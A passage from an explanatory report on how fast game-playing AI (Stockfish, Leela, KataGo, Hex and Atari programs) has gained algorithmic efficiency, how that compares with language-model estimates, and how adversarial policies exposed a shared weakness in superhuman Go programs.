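*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by changing how the network represents relationships between squares. In small test models, the new method matched a standard one with about 60% of the computation, a factor of 1.7. In the full Leela engine, with search, a large version gained more than 100 points over a convolutional network of similar size at each of three time limits. Both sides were versions of Leela, so the gain may be inflated in the same way as Stockfish's. But Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament, and won two other events against about 40 engines each.

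### Recent gains and the effort behind them

Stockfish has continued to improve at a steady rate. In the team's own tests, the largest gain for each of versions 16, 17, 18 and 19 over the previous major version was between 44 and 50 Elo points. The two newest versions came out in January and September 2026. A gain of 44 points means an expected score of only 56%. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many of these game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18, but drawn pairs keep the score close to even.

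The Stockfish team also says that Stockfish 17 (2024) can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 (2021) at roughly the same quality. That means efficiency doubled every 15 months or less over about three years, slightly faster than in Hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13. This comparison avoids the problems of Elo but leaves out the compute used for training.

The computing used for testing is also uncounted. Volunteers lend computers to a system called Fishtest, which plays each proposed change against the current version. According to Monroe and colleagues, the project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 ideas a year. Many of the successful ones bring only tiny gains. One change in May 2026 took 434,784 games to pass its first test, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026). It won 111,417 and lost 110,528, an advantage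 of about 0.7 Elo points.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of Fishtest tests as a measure of research effort. Epoch AI converted Stockfish's Elo gains into an efficiency factor, A, and fitted a standard model from economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here E is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. A positive β means improvements get harder to find as the engine gets better. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort at any moment less than doubles the rate of progress. The ratio r = λ/β is the long-run return to effort. If effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by about 10r% a year.

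The estimate for Stockfish is r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which means that steady growth of 10% a year in effort would eventually bring about 8% a year in efficiency. During the years studied, efficiency grew about 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%, but in the fitted model that gap shrinks as improvements get harder to find. In this model, software that did all its own research on a fixed stock of hardware would improve at an accelerating rate only if r were above 1, which the data do not rule out. Epoch AI calls the chess result weak evidence against such an acceleration, but gives it more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because Stockfish has the best data.

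The estimate has the same problems as any conversion of Elo into compute. It also measures research effort only by the number of tests, although people come up with the ideas being tested, and NNUE came from another game. Epoch AI adds that hardware and software have historically improved together, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try more complex ideas. For example, the Fishtest team can detect a gain of 0.7 points only because it has enough processors to play hundreds of thousands of games.

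## How far the gains carry over to other games and to AI in general

Hernandez and Brown set their two game results beside four from other fields. ImageNet tests image classifiers on labelled photographs, and WMT-14 tests translation.

| Task | Doubling time | Factor | Period | Newer system | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | 25 days | 5x | 2 months | Rerun | OpenAI Five |
| Go | 4 months | 8x | 1 year | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero |
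| WMT-14, higher score | 4 months | 9x | 1 year | Transformer | GNMT |
| WMT-14 | 6 months | 61x | 3 years | Transformer | Seq2Seq |
| ImageNet | 16 months | 44x | 7 years | EfficientNet | AlexNet |
| ImageNet, higher accuracy | 17 months | 10x | 4 years | EfficientNet | ResNet-50 |

By these figures, algorithmic efficiency improved far faster in the games than in image recognition, but the periods measured are too short to extrapolate from. For example, a fivefold gain every two months would compound to 5⁶, or nearly 16,000x, in a year.

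Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing the game rates directly with the others, but still thought the games showed that progress at the largest scale was faster than image recognition suggests. At image recognition's doubling time of 16 months, efficiency grows about 23x in six years. Go had already gained 8x, so another 3x over the next five years would be enough to overtake image recognition. Dota 2 had gained 5x and would need another 5x.

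Those targets look modest only if the first gains were real. If AlphaZero saved nothing over the comparable AlphaGo Zero run, Go would have needed a further gain of 23x or more. KataGo is better evidence of rapid gains. It improved efficiency about 10x over Leela Zero, which copied a 2017 method, within roughly three years, so the doubling time was at most about 11 months.

Hernandez and Brown also argue that all such factors miss the largest gains. A factor can only be calculated once some system has reached the chosen level, so it leaves out whatever made that level reachable. Their example is DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari video games. They suggest that a version scaled up to play Go could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo. That number is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, but the point is sound, because AlphaZero, Rerun and KataGo all repeated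 something that an earlier program had done.

### Why the gains might carry over, and why they might not

The best reason to expect the gains to carry over is that game-playing AI shares methods with other fields of AI. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition to techniques that have little to do with images, such as better-scaled networks and connections that skip layers. The transformer, which cut the compute needed for translation 61-fold, now also improves Leela's chess. Four of the six techniques tested in KataGo don't depend on Go.

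The fields also have heavy investment and a measurable goal in common, and Hernandez and Brown suspect that tasks with both will improve at similar rates. They point to software for mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling. On a set of 1,892 problems, with hardware held fixed, it became about 500,000 times faster in 20 years, doubling in speed every 13 months. (The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark.)

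The gains may not carry over to AI in general, because games are unusually easy to train AI on. Go has exact rules and a clear winner at the end of each game, and a program can generate as many training games as its developers can pay for. Most useful work lacks at least one of these advantages. Researchers also tend to measure tasks on which progress has been fast, as Grace warned. Hernandez and Brown concede that the tasks they studied all had large investment and widely recognised progress, and that the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, such as some reasoning tasks.

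### Hex and Atari

Hex allows a controlled test of whether results carry over within one game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones rated 2,800 snapshots of these networks on a scale where zero is perfect play. Another program can play perfectly on boards of these sizes.

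The curves had the same shape for every board size. Ratings stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit.

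Jones's results are good evidence that low-compute experiments can predict the results of high-compute ones, but Jones tested only one training algorithm. An efficiency factor measured on a small board would hold on a large one only if the larger board increased the compute needed by the older and newer algorithms by the same proportion.

Jones also measured how training compute trades against playing compute. On the 9×9 board, the fitted relation was

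log₁₀(playing compute) = −1.2 × log₁₀(training compute) + 0.004 × rating + 29

With ten times as much training, a program can reach the same rating using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play (a factor of 10^1.2), until there is no search left to remove. This trade-off can distort comparisons of training runs. If a newer program searches 15 times as much during test matches, it can match an older program's rating with a tenth of the training and seem ten times as efficient, even though it learns no better.

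Dorner (2021) counted samples instead of operations for video games and simulated robots in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. Dorner used published training curves to find how many samples each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. The number needed on Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

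These rates are similar to those for compute, but they measure savings in samples. An algorithm can need fewer samples by learning from each one many times, which takes more compute. Researchers retuned an Atari program called Rainbow to need less than a tenth as many samples, but compute per sample rose by a factor of up to 32, so total compute could have tripled. Most of the improvements in Dorner's data required a much smaller increase in compute.

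Dorner also concludes that roughly half of the progress on Atari games came from using more samples. Between 2015 and the largest later projects, the number of frames used per game rose 450-fold, to the equivalent of 47.6 years of play. The best median score doubled every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, but every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Physical robots can't quickly collect decades of experience, and Dorner could not measure progress on them because so few researchers had used the relevant benchmarks.

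Dorner chose popular tasks and acknowledges that progress is probably faster on popular tasks. The trends also can't continue for long. If the fastest one did, a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

### Language models

Most recent estimates of algorithmic progress concern language models, and their method differs from that of the game figures. Because nobody retrains old and new language models side by side at full size, researchers infer progress from published scores and estimates of training compute.

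Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as

C = k log F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the three generations give 4x, 5x and 20x, and with statistical error the range runs from 1x to 50x.

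A simpler method tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for many levels and averages the trends using subjective weights. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho lists a median of only 16x from the same line of work. Ho's best guess, which tries to include training after the initial phase of learning from text, is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, from a 2024 study.

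Other work measures the cost of running models, which corresponds to the compute used to play in games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in prices for openly available models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one such estimate with three based on training.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
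|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI | Training, catching up to known levels | 60x | |
| Epoch AI | Training, all stages | 10x | 2x–50x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running | 3x | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

The 8x figure for Go is not evidence that the fields progress similarly, even though it falls in the middle of this table. It is probably based on mismatched training runs, and the language estimates vary so widely that almost any number would fit among them.

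Much of the gain in language models may also come from a source that board games lack. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of it, including text that one model writes to train another. In one early example, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, just as a count of Stockfish's training compute would exclude Leela's. A program like KataGo has to generate its own games, and Wu counted the compute this took, though some of KataGo's techniques also work by producing better training data.

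Tadepalli compares published estimates of r, the long-run return to research effort. Chess has the lowest central estimate, 0.83, compared with 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess (0.53–1.12) and language models (1.07–3.21) overlap, so the order could be wrong. But if chess programs were unusually easy to improve, the chess estimate would probably be higher.

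### Gains that depend on scale

Each of these estimates gives a single number for progress, which makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small savings that did not seem to grow with scale.

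Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below those budgets, so the extrapolation is very long. If the estimate is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from using these two at increasing scale.

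The measured efficiency gain in Go could depend on the rating at which two programs are compared. Suppose an older program gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute and a newer one gains 500, and that at some rating the newer program needs a tenth of the compute. To climb another 1,000 points, the older program needs 10^2.5 times as much compute and the newer one 10^2 times, so the efficiency factor grows from 10 to about 32. At 1,000 points below the starting rating the factor is only about 3, and at 2,000 points below, the two programs need the same compute. A measurement at a single rating would give only one of these factors.

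KataGo's 50x reduction in compute relative to ELF OpenGo was measured at roughly ELF's level of play. Several of KataGo's techniques helped more later in training, so the factor may well be smaller at amateur level and might have been larger at levels ELF never reached. By 2022, KataGo's strongest network had used about 30 times as much compute as the run in that comparison.

The measured gain also depends on which older system is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern language models would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. They also found that improvements overlap. In one set of experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x. The 9.1x obtained by multiplying the gains from KataGo's six techniques could therefore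 be too high, not too low as Wu suspected.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that developers find algorithms that suit large runs because they are planning large runs. It suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs. KataGo, which Wu designed to learn Go with little compute, is at least consistent with that.

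It also matters whether a gain extends what AI can do or reduces the compute needed for something it can already do. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, warns that algorithms may bring the second kind of gain faster. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this for language models. It finds that compute drives most progress among the strongest models, while technical improvements have their largest effects on weaker ones. The Go and Dota 2 factors all describe reductions in the compute needed to reach a known level of play, so they are weak evidence about how fast algorithms improve the best systems.

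### Equal ratings and unequal skill

Every efficiency factor for games assumes that two programs with the same rating are equally good. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Jones calls this second assumption the system's central limitation.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs to beat KataGo, using a method like AlphaZero's but with a fixed copy of KataGo as the opponent. During its search, the attacking program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

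Wang and colleagues blocked that trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, then trained a second attacker. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. Against KataGo with the passing rule, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 playouts per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million playouts, KataGo without the passing rule lost 72% of games.

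Both attackers lose to human amateurs. Training the second took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, so judging it only by its games against KataGo would give an efficiency factor of more than 7.

The attack does not overturn the 50x figure. It also beats other superhuman Go programs, so there is no sign that KataGo gained its lead over ELF by being more fragile. But it shows that matches between similar programs can miss a serious weakness they all share.

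The weakness has also been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Later work continued on both training and network design. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an announcement that KataGo "should be partially resistant" to ring attacks. It also cites a proposed defence based on transformers. Training a program to resist attacks uses compute without necessarily improving its results against ordinary opponents, so a program that became harder to exploit could look less efficient on the Elo scale.
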